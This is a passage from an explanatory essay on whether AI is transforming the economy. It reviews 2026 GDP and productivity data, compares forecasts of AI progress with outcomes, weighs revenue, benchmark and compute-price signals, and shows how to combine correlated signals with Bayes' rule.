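Sales can also understate AI's benefits if competition keeps prices far below what the service is worth to customers, or if people use it for free. Much of that benefit isn't counted in GDP either. The Stanford lab plans to add a measure of these benefits to its tracker.

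A firm may grow by taking sales from other firms. Suppose an industry has sales of $100 billion, and the companies that use AI most increase their sales from $10 billion to $16 billion. If $5 billion of that increase comes from rivals, those companies grow by 60%, their rivals shrink by nearly 6%, and the industry grows by 1%.

### National figures in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by software and the AI buildout.

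This does not show that the surge in the table has begun. The annual rate is a single quarter's growth of about 1.1% extended over a year, and short-term estimates collected by Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, put the following quarter's rate at 2.9%. Building a data centre also raises GDP, whether or not the data centre proves useful. Imported equipment is subtracted, so if a company spends $10 billion on servers and $8 billion of that goes abroad, the direct addition to output is $2 billion. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that AI-related investment had given demand an outsized boost but that its contribution to GDP growth was smaller once they subtracted imports.

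Productivity is a better guide to what AI does for its users. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is respectable but below the 2.5% of the late 1990s, and economists disagree about AI's part in it. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data, and now sees signs of AI in the national figures.

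The timing favours the Federal Reserve economists, though an effect of a few tenths of a point would fit both views. The US national accounts don't give the answer directly because they have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*.

Productivity gains are easier to see in individual industries than in national figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. This sector nearly always does better than the rest, but 13.7% is also 6 points above its own average since 2010 of 7.7%. If the sector produces about 5% of national output, those 6 points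 add only 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

That is the expected pattern for an early, concentrated gain. But the sector includes the data centres that supply AI, so the figures may reflect the boom in selling AI more than the benefits of using it. Gordon raised the same objection about computer makers in the 1990s. The sector also employs only 1.8% of workers. A similar break in insurance or retail would be much stronger evidence.

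### How forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd made some of the forecasts himself for a forecasting panel in August 2025. Others came from AI researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
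|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
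| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

Even the revenue figure in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was too low. The worst forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026.

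Todd's title is too sweeping for forecasts made only a year ahead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also nearly right about a benchmark of AI research tasks and fairly close on two others, though they were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Errors seem to have grown with the length of the forecast, as expected if people underestimated the growth rate rather than the starting point.

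The revenue forecasts were closer than the dollar gap suggests, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, sales rise from $38 billion to $65 billion in under three months. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was further off in time. It put the 2030 score at 97%, a level AI had almost reached more than three years early.

Revenue may also be the one measure on which Todd was too optimistic. The median forecast for the leading developers' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue in November plus four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $118 billion, so the forecast will probably be too high unless other developers make up most of the difference. Bookkeeping limits how precisely anyone can score such forecasts. The $20 billion correction to OpenAI's reported revenue was twice the margin by which the two companies had beaten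 the superforecasters.

Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People who dismissed AI's progress as hype were badly wrong about what models could do and how much customers would pay. But anyone who took that progress as a warning of large economic change by now would also have been wrong.

### Whether revenue moved before benchmarks

In the spring of 2026, Todd called revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but customers stop paying for a product that does not help them. Anthropic's revenue had tripled in three months, a pace that would multiply it 81-fold in a year, and the leading developers' combined revenue growth seemed to be speeding up. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether growth was really accelerating, and asked whether Anthropic would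 keep its pace or slow to OpenAI's once it could no longer gain market share.

By the third quarter, growth seemed to have slowed. Both companies grew by just under 50% that quarter, a rate of nearly fivefold a year, which is close to the developers' combined growth in 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat through November.

An analyst who relied on revenue would therefore have grown more worried in the spring and less worried in the autumn. But METR found, in an assessment that ended in late October, that Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice the earlier rate. Revenue can slow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as price cuts or a shortage of computers, and Todd had doubted in the spring that there was enough computing power to sustain such growth.

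Benchmark progress also appears to have sped up before revenue growth did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible growth curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of them. The best explanation was a break in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The developers' revenue growth picked up only in 2025.

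The benchmark signal looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Epoch AI published this analysis in April 2026, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

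Revenue could in principle have shown whether models were also becoming more useful at work that is hard to score, but total sales do not settle the question because some of the fastest-growing products were tools for programming, which is easier to score. So far, revenue has not clearly revealed a capability that benchmarks had missed. It did show that gains on benchmarks carried over into products people would pay for, which the scores alone could not establish.

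The price of computing might be a better market signal, because it changes daily and does not depend on a company's accounts. Todd estimated in the spring that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. That is 20 cents an hour per AI worker, compared with about $50 for a typical office worker. If AI could fully replace such workers, companies would bid up the rental price of chips until the gap narrowed. Rental prices, which used to fall by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. But Carollo and colleagues report that the data-centre boom has driven up the cost of inputs such as memory chips, so rental prices can rise because supply is scarce as well as because AI is more capable.

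### Combining the signals

Since each indicator is weak by itself, it is natural to look for several that agree. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. Suppose someone puts the chance that a transformation will start within five years at 20%. A signal appears 80% of the time if it will and 30% of the time if it will not. Once the signal appears, the chance is

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

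Using odds makes the calculation easier to extend. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and each signal that appears multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. A missing signal multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| One signal | 0.67 | 40% |
| Two independent signals | 1.78 | 64% |
| Three independent signals | 4.74 | 83% |
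| Three signals that share one cause | 0.67 | 40% |
| One signal present, another absent | 0.19 | 16% |

Three signals with the same cause provide no more evidence than one, because they always appear together, much as growth in Cisco's sales and in the number of online shops did during the dot-com boom.

Even partial overlap makes the combined signals much weaker evidence. Suppose that when no transformation is coming, an investment boom sets off all three signals in 20% of cases, and in the remaining cases each has an independent 12.5% chance of going off. Each signal still gives a false alarm 30% of the time, but all three do so together in about 20% of cases, instead of the 2.7% expected from independent signals. If the signals remain independent when a transformation is coming, seeing all three raises the chance of a transformation to only 39%, compared with 83% if false alarms were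 also independent.

Counting up the ratings on Stanford's tracker could mislead, because several of its series can rise for the same reason. Three of its six positive series measure computers, software or research as a share of businesses' assets. A boom in building data centres could raise at least two of these, along with electricity generation and perhaps interest rates. AI developers' revenue and the price of computing could rise in the same boom. Adjusted revenue per worker at insurers and retailers would add more evidence, because its usual sources of error, such as outsourcing or a popular product, have little to do with investment in AI.

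The results also depend on error rates that nobody has been able to measure. If the signal appeared 60% of the time without a transformation, instead of 30%, seeing it once would raise the estimated chance of a transformation only from 20% to 25%. Anyone using this method should publish the assumed rates with their results, so that others can see how much of the estimate comes from the data.

A missing signal is evidence against a transformation only if the signal should have appeared by now. If AI developers' sales soared while their customers' productivity stayed flat for several years, that would be a good reason to doubt that a transformation was under way. Ordinary national growth in the first year would be a much weaker reason. If growth would look ordinary 95% of the time in the first year of a transformation and 97% of the time otherwise, seeing ordinary growth would lower the estimated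 probability of a transformation from 40% to about 39.5%.
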